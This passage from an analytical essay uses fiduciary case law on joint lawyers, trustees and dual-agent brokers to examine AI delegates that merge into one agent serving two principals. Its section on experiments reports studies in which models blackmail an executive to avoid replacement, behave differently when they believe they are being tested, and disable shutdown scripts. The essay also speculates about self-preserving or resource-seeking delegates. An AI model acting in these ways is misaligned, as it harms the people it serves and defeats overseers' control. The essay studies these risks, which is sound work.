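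A defender of mergers could say that an actual conflict never arises. The joint agent owes each principal only a duty to pursue the agreed sum faithfully, so the option with the highest score satisfies both duties. English courts do generally let informed principals narrow an agent's duties by contract. The argument is persuasive for trade-offs that Ana could foresee when she agreed to the weights. It is weak for the shipping company's offer, unless the delegates had agreed on a floor that ruled out such offers.

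### Why one duty does not excuse breaking another

In 1990 a developer, Ian Hilton, agreed to build six flats and sell them to Neil Bromage in a deal worth £350,000. The Blackpool solicitors Barker Booth and Eastwood acted for both men. According to Estates Gazette's *Law lords issue guidance on professional conflicts of interest*, Hilton did not know that Bromage was a former bankrupt who had just left prison. The firm knew, because it had represented Bromage at his fraud trial (Getzler 2006, *Fiduciary Duty*). It had also lent him the deposit. Bromage could not pay, and the deal ruined Hilton.

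The Court of Appeal held in 2002 that the firm should not have acted for both men but had no duty to tell Hilton about the convictions. As Law Gazette's *No need to give up client secrets, court tells solicitors* reported, one client's information stayed confidential even from another client in the same deal. On that view, the firm's duty to Bromage reduced what it owed Hilton.

The House of Lords unanimously reversed this decision in 2005, holding that a solicitor who takes on two conflicting duties must perform both and is liable if he breaches either. CMS's *Potential pitfalls in acting for both sides* adds that the professional rule then in force banned a firm from acting for both sides once a conflict arose, even with the clients' informed consent. Hilton's solicitor told the Law Gazette that under the earlier ruling a solicitor was better off acting for two clients than for one, since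 each duty restricted the other.

The Court of Appeal had taken the same approach in *Moody v Cox and Hatt* (1917). It considered a solicitor who acts for both buyer and seller and knows of a flaw in the seller's title to the land. The seller may sue him if he reveals the flaw, and the buyer may sue him if he keeps quiet. The court thought this predicament was his own fault for taking on both clients.

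The same problem could arise between delegates before any merger. Suppose one provider runs both Ana's delegate and Ben's, and Ben's data show he is nearly bankrupt. Ana's delegate recommends the merger without mentioning this. If the provider owed Ana a duty of loyalty, *Hilton* suggests that its promise of privacy to Ben would be no defence. The provider should have declined to handle one side of the deal. It might argue that it walls off each user's data, so neither delegate could see the other's. Law firms make similar arguments about their internal barriers, but the Model Rules normally treat a whole firm as one lawyer when a client conflict arises.

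*Hilton* depends on two conditions that a joint agent may not meet. First, the firm owed Hilton a contractual duty, whereas Greenwood found no provider that had accepted a duty of loyalty to consumers. Second, the firm could pay damages. A joint agent may hold only what Ana and Ben put into it, and then part of Ana's compensation would come from her own money. For the rule to work, a provider or an insurer with its own assets would have to back the joint agent.

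### The lawyer for the situation

Some lawyers have thought the profession too suspicious of joint service. The best known is Louis Brandeis, a Boston lawyer who often arranged business and family affairs for everyone involved. Separate lawyers cost more and can turn a manageable disagreement into a lawsuit. A lawyer who has heard all sides can look for a solution that a lawyer for only one side would not propose. The joint agent finds (75, 75) in much the same way.

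Brandeis's opponents attacked this practice in 1916, when the Senate held hearings on his nomination to the Supreme Court. In 1907 James Lennox, whose family's leather business could not pay its debts, had come to Brandeis for help. On Brandeis's advice, the family assigned the business to his law partner to run for the creditors. The arrangement broke down, Brandeis's firm helped put the business into bankruptcy, and Lennox hired another lawyer, Sherman Whipple. Lennox had thought Brandeis was working for him, but Whipple testified that when he asked Brandeis whom he had been acting for, Brandeis called himself counsel for the situation.

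The ABA's first code of ethics, the Canons of 1908, would have allowed joint service with the "express consent of all concerned given after a full disclosure", as Leveque notes in an article on conflicts in transactional work. The complaint in the Lennox case was that Lennox had never knowingly given such consent. The Senate confirmed Brandeis by 47 votes to 22.

In 1983 the ABA gave the role its own rule, Model Rule 2.2. It let a lawyer act as an intermediary between consenting clients if she reasonably believed that the result could suit them all, that each could make informed decisions, and that a failed attempt carried little risk of serious harm to any of them. She had to withdraw if any client asked, and then could not act for any of them in the matter. The ABA deleted the rule in 2002. Its reform commission had found that lawyers did not understand how an intermediary differed from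 a lawyer with two clients. Those who disliked the strict withdrawal terms could say they were acting under Rule 1.7 instead. The comments to Rule 1.7 still cover the practice, and the Tennessee Supreme Court's *Tenn. R. Sup. Ct. 1.7* refers "candid and non-adversarial" joint work to a separate Rule 2.2.

Ana and Ben would have trouble meeting the old rule's condition about failure, because a failed merger could hurt both of them once they have pooled their money and secrets. The Lennox case also points to a danger that is greater with software. If the joint agent keeps the app, name and voice of Ana's old delegate, she may still think it works only for her. A provider could reduce that risk by giving the joint agent a different name and having it remind her that it also serves Ben.

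### AI fiduciaries with several principals

In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Benthall and Shekman set out a procedure for building AI systems that comply with fiduciary duties. The designer identifies the system's context and its principals, assesses each principal's interests, combines them if there are several principals, and then checks the system for loyalty and care. They think consent alone does not satisfy the duty, because people agree to terms they haven't read and an interface can steer them. The design must ensure, as far as possible, that a principal consents only when doing so is in her interests. This resembles the lawyer's obligation to judge a conflict before asking for consent.

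They borrow the duty of impartiality from the law of trusts and companies for agents with several principals. This duty allows a fiduciary to treat principals unequally, but not out of self-interest or favouritism, and the fiduciary must be guided by the purpose of the relationship. Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 could therefore be impartial if Ben had put up most of the money for a shared project. The comments to Rule 1.7 seem stricter because they refer to an equal duty of loyalty to each client. But lawyers set up companies for partners with unequal shares, so equal loyalty can't always require equal benefits.

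Benthall and Shekman warn that any method of combining interests involves a moral choice. They cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which every voting system that picks one winner from ranked ballots gives one voter all the power, limits the result to two possibilities, or can reward insincere voting. A joint agent that adds up utilities doesn't use ranked ballots, but Ana's delegate could still gain by tripling her numbers. Benthall and Shekman suggest assessing people's interests separately from combining them, which would make such manipulation harder.

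They also suggest leaving some outcomes unranked. The joint agent would rank one outcome above another only if it was better for someone and worse for nobody. It would then reject the contract in favour of (75, 75), but it could not choose among the four outcomes open to the merger, because switching from any one of them to another would help one person and hurt the other. It would have to return that choice to Ana and Ben, who would keep control but lose some of the convenience that made a merger attractive.

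A loyal system could still betray a particular goal, as one of Benthall and Shekman's legal examples shows. Trustees who invest money follow a standard of prudence based on financial theory, and need not avoid certain businesses because one beneficiary objects on political grounds. Benthall and Shekman note that a statute could define users' interests in a similar way, though they recognise that this may ignore real differences between people. A joint agent held to such a standard might value the wetland as land and recreation, and leave out Ana's promise to her father.

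### An agent that cannot withdraw

If joint clients fall out, the lawyer must ordinarily stop acting for all of them, according to the comment quoted in Washington State Bar News' *Common Problems With Common Representation* (2022). She can't keep the more profitable client and drop the other like a "hot potato". Cameron and Little explain in *Conflicts, Waivers Walls Materials* that lawyers sometimes get more leeway when an outside event creates the conflict. A joint agent could rarely use that excuse, because anyone who merged Ana's interests with Ben's could have foreseen the conflict.

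In Dai's version of a merger, the original AIs hand over everything they have, so there may be no separate delegates left to take over. Such a joint agent could not meet the lawyers' rules, or Millett's fourth rule, when an actual conflict arose. The delegates could instead keep dormant copies of themselves, record what each side contributed, and require the joint agent to stop and return what it could whenever either principal asked.

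A right to leave would make the bet on the weather hard to sustain. After a dry season, Ana would leave before the joint agent built the full harbour, so Ben would have no reason to offer her the bet. Losing the bet should not trouble a loyal delegate much, since Ana and Ben expected to gain from it only because they disagreed about the rain. Opportunism is a more serious problem. Once Ana had paid for an embankment, Ben could threaten to leave unless she accepted a lower weight. Leaving also would not restore a corner of the wetland the joint agent had already dredged.

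Yip and Low (2021), in *Reconceptualising Fiduciary Regulation in Actual Conflicts*, argue that courts should often treat an actual conflict as something for the fiduciary to manage, since it may be too late to avoid. A joint agent could pass a disputed decision, such as the shipping company's offer, back to two separate delegates and continue to run the reserve and the harbour. Under the lawyers' rules, it could do even this only if it could still serve both people diligently in the remaining work and both gave informed consent.

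## Trustees with a stake of their own

A lawyer with two clients has a conflict of interest because she owes loyalty to both, but a trustee with only one beneficiary can also have a conflict if he stands to gain from how he manages her property. Trust lawyers have long disagreed about whether he may keep such a gain when she gains too. Their debate is directly relevant to the delegate that could get its principal 60 by working alone and 70 through a joint agent.

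### A market lease and a block of shares

In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of Romford market for a child. When the lease was about to expire, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused because he could not enforce the terms against a child, so the trustee took the new lease himself. Lord Chancellor King made him transfer it to the child and hand over the profits. King conceded that it might seem hard for the trustee to be "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But he thought few trustees would renew a lease for a child if they could have it themselves whenever the landlord refused.

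The child in *Keech* lost nothing that the landlord had been willing to give him, and in *Boardman v Phipps* (1967) the trust even made money. The trust owned just over a quarter of a private company. Its solicitor, Tom Boardman, and one of the beneficiaries planned to reorganise the company and sell some of its assets. They needed more shares to do this, but the trust declined to buy them, so the two men used their own money, relying on information they had gained while representing the trust. The trust made about £47,000 and they made about £75,000. Another beneficiary sued, and the House of Lords ordered them by three votes to two to give up their profit, less a generous payment for their work. Langbein (2005), in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty*, objects that the trust would have been worse off if they had done nothing.

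A provider could end up in Boardman's position. Suppose it earns a fee from a merger that raises Ana's utility from 55 to 75. If it owed her the same duty, it would have to give up the fee unless she had given informed consent, no matter how much she gained from the merger.

### No further inquiry

Under the sole-interest rule, a trustee must manage the trust only for the beneficiary. If he buys trust property for himself, she can cancel the sale without showing that the price was unfair or that she lost anything. American lawyers call this the "no further inquiry" rule because the court stops once it finds the conflict. Chancellor James Kent of New York adopted the English rule in 1816. The rule was meant "to bar the more effectually every avenue to fraud" (quoted in Baron, 1998, *Self Dealing Trustees and the Exoneration Clause*).

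The rule can punish people who were trying to help. Langbein describes *In re Kilmer's Will*, a 1946 New York case in which the executors of an estate had to sell land to pay taxes. They had a good offer from an investor named Cohen, but one executor, Ely, thought the Woolworth company would pay more. The others agreed to wait on the condition that Ely would buy the land himself at Cohen's price if both buyers dropped out. Both did, so Ely bought it. Years later some of the beneficiaries had the sale cancelled, although the judge had no doubt that Ely had acted in good faith and paid a fair price.

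In a 1955 Illinois case, a landowner died fifteen days before planting season. Her trustee, Colbrook, already farmed her land as a tenant, and he renewed his own lease for a year because it was late to find another tenant. Although he told two beneficiaries beforehand and the trust lost nothing, the court gave the trust his profit from the crop.

Only the beneficiary can cancel such a deal, so she can wait to see how it turns out. If Ana had the same right against a merger, she could keep the merger while it went well and cancel it after a dry season. Ben would hesitate to pay for an embankment on those terms, unless the law protected him as someone who had done nothing wrong.

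### Langbein's best-interest rule

John Langbein, a legal historian at Yale, wants courts to consider whether the deal was good for the beneficiary. They would still presume that a trustee with a conflict had acted wrongly, but the trustee could rebut this by proving that he acted prudently and in the beneficiary's best interest. The test would be what a prudent trustee would have done with the facts available at the time. An honest deal could therefore stand even if it later lost money, but a trustee could not defend a foolish deal by showing that he sincerely believed in it.

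Much of his argument is historical. English judges settled the strict rule around 1800, when the Court of Chancery was very bad at finding facts. Witnesses answered written questions drafted by the lawyers, nobody could cross-examine them, and until 1813 the Lord Chancellor was the court's only judge. If a court can't tell a fair deal from a crooked one, it makes some sense to ban both. Langbein calls the result "Bleak House law", after the Dickens novel about a long-running Chancery suit. Modern courts can order a trustee to produce documents and question him in person, and professional trustees keep records that are hard to falsify.

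Langbein also thinks the rule deters too much. Suppose a trust has to sell a Monet, and the trustee puts it up for auction at Sotheby's. The trustee would pay more than any other bidder, but he doesn't bid because the beneficiary could later claim any profit he made on the painting. The trust therefore gets a lower price. The standard defence of the rule is that the trustee might scare off other bidders by disparaging the painting. Langbein finds this absurd at Sotheby's, though he accepts that it could happen at a country land sale.

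Legislatures and courts have already made large exceptions. American trustees may charge reasonable fees, and in many states a bank trustee may deposit trust money with itself. A trustee can also ask a court to approve a conflicted deal in advance, and the court considers whether the deal is in the beneficiary's best interest. Langbein wants to let a trustee make the same case afterwards. A trustee who could sensibly have gone to court first would have to pay the reasonable costs of a beneficiary who sued.

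A merger could pass this test. Ana's delegate could show that a joint agent with equal weights was likely to give her 75 when the best contract gave her 55, and that the delegate had insisted on a floor. But this would justify only the decision to merge. Langbein's trustee may benefit from a deal as long as he chose it for the beneficiary's sake. Langbein cites a federal appeals court that let pension trustees make decisions that also benefited the employer, provided they acted "with an eye single to the interests of the participants". A joint agent that prefers (60, 85) to (75, 75) because Ben has more weight can't use this defence, because it has chosen the worse option for Ana.

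Langbein also gives a reason why an agent needs the softer rule less than a trustee does. The person who set up a trust is often dead and can't approve a deal that nobody foresaw, whereas an agent can usually ask the principal. Ana's delegate can contact her, so if it has good evidence that the merger would help her, it can show her that evidence before it merges. It needs a best-interest defence only if it merges without asking.

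Some agents do act for people they can't ask. A power of attorney often appoints a husband or daughter, who may also be an heir, to manage the affairs of someone who has lost mental capacity. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, quoted in JD Supra's *Sole Interest or Best Interest*, an agent who acts carefully "for the best interest of the principal" is therefore not liable merely because he also benefits. This is a good model for a delegate whose principal can't be consulted, but a weak excuse for one whose principal will soon be available to ask.

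### Leslie's defence of the strict rule

Melanie Leslie, a trust scholar at Cardozo School of Law, answered Langbein in *In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule* (William & Mary Law Review, vol. 47, issue 2, 2005). She thinks concealment is still a serious problem. Beneficiaries often know little about the trust's affairs and can't easily tell when a trustee has taken advantage of them. The trustee decides what goes into the records and knows far more about the property. If he could defend himself by proving that a deal was fair, beneficiaries who discovered the deal would face an expensive argument over valuations before they recovered anything, and many would give up.

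Her second argument concerns deterrence. Company directors face pressure from share prices, regulators and investors who can sell, but a trust beneficiary usually can't leave. Little besides conscience and the fear of a lawsuit keeps the trustee honest. Under a simple ban, he knows exactly what he may not do, and Leslie worries that exceptions would weaken the habit of obeying it. She also points to cases in which courts applied the rule less strictly to family members acting as amateur trustees, which suggests that judges can already avoid some harsh results.

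Langbein's best reply on concealment is that trustees now leave a paper trail. An AI delegate could leave a far better one. A provider could store every offer the delegate considered, and an auditor could rerun its decision with the provider's fee removed. But the provider would hold those records, and the reasons a language model writes down don't always include what affected its answer. Ana would also have to suspect something before she asked for an audit.

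Suppose a provider's delegates steer ten million users towards mergers that pay the provider better, costing each user $3. Together the users lose $30 million, but none of them has enough at stake to sue. When individual losses are this small, Langbein's case-by-case inquiry would rarely take place. A flat ban on merging without consent would be easier to enforce, because a tester could check whether a delegate ever merged without asking, without working out what each merger was worth to each user.

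Deterrence would have to work on the provider, because a delegate has no profits to lose. Before a merger, competition may also protect Ana, since she can switch to another company's delegate if hers serves her badly. After the merger, she may be unable to leave without losing what she put in, which makes her more like a trust beneficiary than a shareholder. Leslie's case for a strict rule is therefore stronger for the joint agent than for Ana's original delegate.

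### Loyalty without a financial loss

Other defences of strict loyalty don't depend on how often fiduciaries cheat. *Liberty in Loyalty* bases the duty on a republican idea of freedom, in which a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power over her, even if that person treats her well. On this theory, loyalty exists mainly to stop a fiduciary from dominating the people he acts for. A merger that made Ana richer could still wrong her if it let an agent trade away her interests without her authorisation.

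In *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out*, Galoob and Leib argue that loyalty depends partly on how a fiduciary deliberates, and that the fiduciary's commitment must not be too flimsy. A delegate could deliberate loyally about a merger by considering only what it would do for Ana, but the resulting joint agent would count Ben's gains as reasons in their own right. On this account, a joint agent could give Ana 75 and still be less loyal than a delegate that got her 55. That seems right as a description of loyalty, but it doesn't settle whether Ana should want the more loyal agent.

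### The bargain the parties would have made

In *Contract and Fiduciary Duty* (1993), Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel treat a fiduciary relationship as a contract in which it would cost too much to spell out everything the agent should do. They argue that courts should use the duty of loyalty to fill the gaps with whatever terms the parties would have agreed to if bargaining had been cheap and promises fully enforceable. In a passage Langbein quotes, they warn that a broader rule risks "fewer agents, or higher costs of hiring agents".

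This theory is the most favourable to merging without express consent. Suppose Ana had considered all the mergers her delegate might one day join on the day she got it. If she expected to gain on average, she might have told it to join any merger expected to give her at least ten points more than she could get otherwise. A court following Easterbrook and Fischel could read that instruction into her agreement with the provider.

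But a court guesses at a bargain because the parties could not have discussed everything in advance. Ana's delegate can ask her about a particular merger when it comes up. Asking takes almost no effort, but explaining the merger well enough for her to give an informed answer takes much more. That effort might justify skipping the question when two neighbours want to buy electricity together, but it is a poor reason to skip it when the wetland is at stake.

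The guess could also be wrong for a particular user. Most users might accept any merger that improved their prospects, but Ana would not, because of her promise to her father. A court that supplied the typical user's terms would bind her to a trade she had refused. If the default were a ban, users who like mergers could lift it with a general instruction, and a provider that wanted them to do so would have to explain why. If mergers were allowed by default, Ana might not learn that she needed to object until her delegate had already merged.

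### What a delegate or its provider could gain

Trustees are a concern in trust law because they have uses of their own for the money. A delegate can't spend a profit, but training could give it tendencies that affect its choices in a similar way. One would be a tendency to keep itself running. In Dai's version of a merger, a third AI replaces both delegates, so a delegate with this tendency would turn down mergers that were good for Ana. If the deal instead made Ana's delegate the joint agent and shut down Ben's, the same tendency would make her delegate too willing to merge. A tendency to acquire resources would usually favour merging, because the joint agent controls two budgets.

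The provider's interests are easier to identify. Fees would give it a reason to encourage mergers, but it might lose a subscription when one agent replaces two. Trustees face similar incentives in both directions. Langbein notes that a trustee who charges a percentage of the assets has a reason not to pay the beneficiaries or let them end the trust.

When one company runs both delegates, it may prefer that its customers merge with each other. Suppose Ana could get 70 by merging with Ben, who uses the same provider, or 75 by merging with a landowner who uses a rival's delegate. Her current contract gives her 55, so a report that compared only before and after would show a 15-point gain from merging with Ben and omit the five points she lost by not merging with the landowner.

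The closest example in trust law is a bank that invests its clients' trusts in its own mutual funds, which nearly every American state allows. The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most states have adopted, does not presume that such an investment creates a conflict of interest. The trustee must still put the beneficiaries first, tell them each year about certain payments, and keep comparing the fund's costs and results with those of its competitors. A similar rule for delegates would require the provider to compare its own mergers with those available through rivals, which would be difficult if the rivals kept their users' offers private.

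### Experiments on AI systems' own stake

*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) tested 16 models from several developers as email agents at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers had deliberately left few other ways to avoid replacement, and they knew of no such behaviour in real use. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested.

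Palisade Research, a non-profit group, ran a simpler test in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). A model worked through a series of easy maths problems and was told that the computer would shut down before it had finished. Some models disabled the shutdown script, in up to 97% of runs in one setting, and some did so despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. They may have done this to finish the task, which developers reward models for, rather than to preserve themselves. The difference matters for Ana, because a delegate that acts only to get its task completed might not resist a joint agent that would complete it instead.

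There is also some evidence that models favour text like their own. In *AI–AI Bias* (2025), Laurito and colleagues gave language models two descriptions of a product, academic paper or film, one written by a person and one by a language model, and had them choose between the two options. The models tended to choose the option that a model had described. The writing style may explain this preference, and the experiment included models as old as GPT-3.5. But if the effect persists, Ana's delegate might overrate a merger proposal because another AI wrote it.

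These models are all more than a year old, and none of the experiments offered a model a merger. A direct test would give a delegate pairs of offers that are equally good for its principal but differ in one respect, such as which delegate survives or which provider gets the fee. Over a thousand pairs, with the order of the offers randomised, an unbiased delegate should choose each kind about half the time. Until someone runs such a test on the delegates people use, a provider has little basis to claim that its delegate has no stake in merging.

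### Combining two trusts

Trust law also has a procedure that closely resembles a merger. Section 417 of the Uniform Trust Code lets a trustee combine two or more trusts into one. The trustee must first notify the main beneficiaries but doesn't need their consent or a court's approval. The combination must not impair any beneficiary's rights or make it harder to achieve the purposes of any of the trusts.

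Suppose a grandmother and a grandfather each left a trust for the same grandchildren, on nearly the same terms. A bank runs both, charges a minimum fee for each and files two tax returns. If it combines them, the grandchildren pay less and lose nothing. According to the official comment on the section, the trustee may be responsible for combining trusts with identical terms when this would save money. By that reasoning, a loyal delegate might sometimes have a duty to merge.

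The comment adds that a combination becomes harder to justify as the terms of the trusts diverge. The neighbours who buy electricity together would probably pass the test, since both want cheap power and each could still claim a fair share of the savings. Ana and Ben would have more trouble, because their merger is meant to preserve her wetland and build his harbour, and serving one purpose tends to damage the other.

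Even if (75, 75) serves Ana's purpose better than the contract does, as a defender could argue, without a floor the joint agent would later sacrifice that purpose to the shipping company's offer. Raising her overall utility by giving up the wetland and paying her well would also fail the test, because § 417 protects a trust's purposes as well as its beneficiaries' rights.

The word "rights" creates a further difficulty. If Ana is entitled to an agent who works only for her, any full merger impairs that right, and notice alone could never be enough. The grandchildren had no such right, because each trustee already had to consider all of them.

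Trustees have found a way to pool money from separate trusts while staying loyal to each one. Small trusts can't afford to buy many different investments, but the law used to bar trustees from mixing the assets of separate trusts, partly to stop them from playing favourites. Legislatures lifted the ban for common trust funds, which work like a mutual fund run by the trustee. If Ana's trust puts in $100,000 and Ben's puts in $300,000, hers gets a quarter of whatever the fund earns. Nobody has to weigh her interests against his, because they have the same interest in the fund. Delegates could copy this by pooling the budget for a shared embankment while continuing to bargain separately over the wetland.

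### Serving several people from the start

Many trusts have several beneficiaries who want different things. A man might leave his wife the income from $1 million for life, with the capital going to his children when she dies. Bonds that pay 5% would give her $50,000 a year, but inflation might erode the capital left to the children. Shares that pay 2% would give her $20,000 a year, with more growth for the children. Section 803 of the Uniform Trust Code requires the trustee to act impartially, with due regard for each beneficiary's interest. If the trust document puts the wife's comfort first, the trustee may favour income.

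Benthall and Shekman, who proposed this duty for AI systems with several principals, could cite such trusts as proof that one fiduciary can loyally serve people whose interests conflict. But the wife and children never had separate trustees. They received their shares as a gift from a man who also chose the trustee, the trust's purposes and how far one person's interests should yield to another's. The trustee is impartial largely by following those choices.

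When Ana and Ben merge their delegates, each brings property and an agent that had worked only for its owner. No one with authority over them has decided how to weigh a wetland against a harbour, so a joint agent told to be impartial would still lack the terms that a trustee follows. Ana's and Ben's separate delegates would first have to bargain over those terms.

The duty of impartiality fits better when people choose a shared agent at the outset. A couple might set up one agent to run their household, knowing that it will sometimes put his work trip ahead of her concert. Neither gives up a loyal agent, and both can see whom the shared one serves. If they each had an agent first and the two merged overnight to save on subscriptions, the new agent might make the same decisions about trips and concerts. But she might still confide in it about whether to leave him, unaware that it now serves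 him too.

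## Brokers who act for both buyer and seller

A delegate that bargains over the weights of a joint agent has much the same job as a broker selling a house. The broker must try to get the owner the best terms he can, not just a sale that leaves the owner better off. Company directors sometimes have the same duty when they sell a company. Ana's delegate could therefore breach its duty by agreeing to a merger that improves her position, if it could have got her a higher weight. Brokers sometimes act for both the buyer and the seller, and economists have measured how this affects the price.

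### The broker who reveals that his client would take less

In the Arizona Supreme Court case *Haymes v. Rogers* (1950), Haymes had listed his land with the broker Rogers for $9,500. Rogers's salesman told a couple named Pour that he had another offer of $8,250, that Haymes would probably refuse it, and that they could probably buy the land for $8,500. The Pours went straight to Haymes and bought it for $8,500. Rogers sued for his 5% commission of $425, and a jury found for him.

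In June 1950 the court held that the salesman had betrayed Haymes and that Rogers had lost his commission. An agent usually knows how eager his client is to sell, and a buyer who learns this can hold out for a lower price. The court quoted a California decision in which an owner hired a broker to find a tenant on the "best terms obtainable".

When the Arizona Supreme Court reheard the case that October, it repeated that a broker owes his client the utmost good faith. But it now thought the evidence of bad faith was close enough that a jury should decide, and it ordered a new trial. The salesman had at least steered the Pours to a price above the other offer. Rogers also testified that Haymes had said he would have accepted $8,500 from the other bidder and paid the full commission.

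Haymes got $250 more than the only other offer, but neither opinion treated this gain as a defense. By the same reasoning, Ana's delegate could not defend a poor weight just by showing that Ana did better than she would have under the contract.

Other courts have applied similar rules. Ferguson reports in a survey of Arizona cases that the broker in *Beckwith v. Clevenger Realty Co.* lost his fee because he told the buyer that the owner was selling for health reasons and would take less. The Rhode Island rule in *Caswell v. Coy* (1929) is more lenient. A broker need not report every detail of the negotiations, and he loses his commission only if he fails to get the highest price obtainable and deliberately withholds facts that might affect the owner's willingness to sell.

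### Two principals in one deal

The Restatement forbids an agent to deal with his principal on behalf of an adverse party unless she consents. Under § 3.14 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent who acts for several principals in the same matter may be a subagent, whom another agent has appointed, or an agent for coprincipals, who have appointed him together. Two sisters who hire one broker to sell a house they inherited are coprincipals. If the broker also acts for the buyer, he has principals on opposite sides, and § 8.06(2) gives him these duties:

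- to deal in good faith with each of them;
- to tell each that he also acts for the other;
- to tell each every other material fact, with the same exceptions as for a single principal;
- otherwise to deal fairly with each.

A joint agent would often be in both positions at once. When it bargains with the shipping company, Ana and Ben are coprincipals who both want a high price. When it decides how much of the wetland to give up for that price, it is handling a transaction between them.

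The list in § 8.06(2) doesn't include getting either principal the best terms, and hardly could, because every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. The Consumer Federation of America's *Real Estate Brokerage* explains that a seller's agent who becomes a dual agent, the usual name for one who represents both sides, can no longer press for a high price for the seller. Ana would have to know that the joint agent would be limited in the same way before she could give informed consent.

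Read literally, the disclosure duty also has an odd result. If neither side has agreed otherwise, the agent must tell the buyer that the seller would take less and tell the seller that the buyer would pay more, because each would like to know. Like a lawyer's joint clients, Ana and Ben would need to agree in advance on whether their agent will share such facts.

Eight American states effectively prohibit dual agency, according to the Consumer Federation of America. Most states require the seller's agreement, but the federation's *Double-Dipping by Real Estate Agents* (2021) found that few sellers object, partly because the agent tells them that agreeing will bring a quick sale. That advice is unreliable because the agent stands to collect both halves of the commission.

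Texas does not permit dual agency, according to the Texas Real Estate Commission's *May a broker act as a dual agent?*, but a broker may serve both parties as an intermediary after notifying them and getting their consent. The legislature created this role in 1996 in recognition of how the market worked, according to the Texas Real Estate Research Center. A firm can assign one agent to the buyer and another to the seller. A provider that runs both Ana's delegate and Ben's could do the same while they bargain over the weights, as long as neither delegate could see the other's data.

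### Consent implied from trade practice

A principal may consent to a conflict without being asked, if everyone knows that agents in that trade have such conflicts. The leading case is *Kelly v. Cooper* (1993), which the Privy Council in London decided on appeal from Bermuda. Kelly had hired a firm of estate agents to sell his house, and his next-door neighbor, Brant, had hired the same firm to sell his own. In April 1985 Ross Perot looked at both houses. Brant accepted Perot's offer of $2 million, and on the same day Perot offered $2.5 million for Kelly's house. The agents passed on the second offer without telling Kelly about the first, and he accepted it.

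Kelly later learned that the Perot family had bought both houses, and argued that he could have charged more had he known. The trial judge agreed and awarded him $200,000. The Privy Council accepted that Perot's interest in both houses was a material fact, since a buyer may pay extra for neighbouring properties. It still rejected the claim, because estate agents can't do their job unless they act for competing sellers, and Kelly knew that these agents did. His contract therefore included an unwritten term that they could act for his rivals and keep his rivals' information confidential.

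Merging could become common practice too. If most delegates merged and split several times a week, and newspapers routinely reported on it, a provider might argue that anyone who takes a delegate agrees to mergers. But the ruling in *Kelly* depended on what Kelly himself knew, so the provider would have to show that Ana knew of the practice. The ruling also depended on necessity. An estate agent who took only one client at a time would soon go out of business, whereas Ana's delegate can serve her well without merging, for example by signing the contract that gives her 55.

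The provider would have a further difficulty, because Kelly and Brant were competitors who never bargained with each other. The Privy Council contrasted their case with the earlier case of *North and South Trust Co. v. Berkeley*. In that case, brokers who had arranged a client's insurance accepted instructions from the insurers while the client was making a claim. They obtained a report for the insurers and refused to show it to the client. The brokers breached their duty because nothing in the arrangement implied that they could work for the other side. The solicitors in *Hilton* had also acted for both sides of one deal, and they too could not use another client's secrets to excuse their silence.

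Trade practice might therefore allow a provider to run delegates for a thousand people who all want the same concert tickets. It would be a weak basis for merging Ana's interests with Ben's, because they are on opposite sides. The neighbours who buy electricity together fall between these two cases, and a well-known custom could plausibly be enough to justify merging their interests.

### What happens to the price

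In *Haymes*, another $1,000 on the price would have given the owner $950 and the broker $50. A broker with that incentive may prefer a quick sale to a higher price. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compared homes that agents sold for clients with homes they sold for themselves. After adjustment for observable features, the agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. Some of the difference could come from features missing from the data, such as a better-kept kitchen, but the longer wait fits the theory that agents hold out for a better price when the money is theirs.

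This gap can arise even when the agent has only one client, so Ana's own delegate may already settle too early if its provider earns more from closing deals than from getting her good terms.

The evidence on dual agency itself is mixed. Kadiyali, Prince and Simon (2012), in *Is Dual Agency in Real Estate a Cause for Concern?*, studied 10,888 sales on Long Island from 2004 to 2007. According to an earlier version, *Is Dual Agency in Real Estate Transactions a Cause for Concern?*, they counted a sale as dual agency if one agency represented both sides, even through different agents. They found no overall effect on price, but this result combined two opposing effects, one where the buyer's interests might suffer and one where the seller's might. They saw little evidence that banning dual agency would make people better off.

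A much larger analysis by the property website Zillow counted a sale as dual agency only if the same individual represented both buyer and seller. According to Real Estate News' *Sellers lose over $2K on typical dual agency transaction* (2026), Zillow reviewed more than 15 million sales from 2023 to 2025, of which 6.8 million met its criteria. Dual agency accounted for 4.7% of sales and cost sellers about $2,165 per sale, or $1.49 billion in total. Zillow (2026) reports a loss for sellers in every year it has analysed.

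The $2,165 is roughly 0.7% of the price if these homes cost about as much as those in Zillow's companion study of private listings. Sellers who agree to a dual agent may also be in a hurry, and might have accepted less anyway. Garza (2026) questioned whether such a complicated market supports this kind of conclusion in the trade press article *Zillow Claims Off-Market Sellers Lost Over $1.3 Billion*, which was mainly about private listings.

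Average prices also can't show whether dual agents treat individual clients loyally. If half of them favoured the seller by $5,000 and half favoured the buyer by the same amount, the average price would not change, even though every agent would have betrayed one client. Ana would have the same problem if a provider published average results for its joint agents, because she would need to know how her own merger compared with what her delegate could have obtained.

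### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed a standard for such comparisons in 1950. He looked for a rule that picks one outcome from everything two bargainers could agree on, given what each gets if they fail to agree. The rule had to meet four conditions:

- No other available outcome is better for one bargainer and at least as good for the other.
- If the two are in identical positions, they gain equally.
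- Changing the scale on which either person's utility is measured doesn't change the outcome.
- Removing an outcome that the rule would not have picked doesn't change the one it picks.

Nash proved that, when the bargainers can also agree on lotteries, only one rule meets all four. It picks the outcome with the largest product of gains over the fallback. If Ana and Ben each get 40 from continuing to fight, the product for an outcome x is:

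N(x) = (A(x) − 40) × (B(x) − 40)

| Outcome (Ana, Ben) | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (55, 55), the contract | 15 | 15 | 225 |
| (90, 40) | 50 | 0 | 0 |
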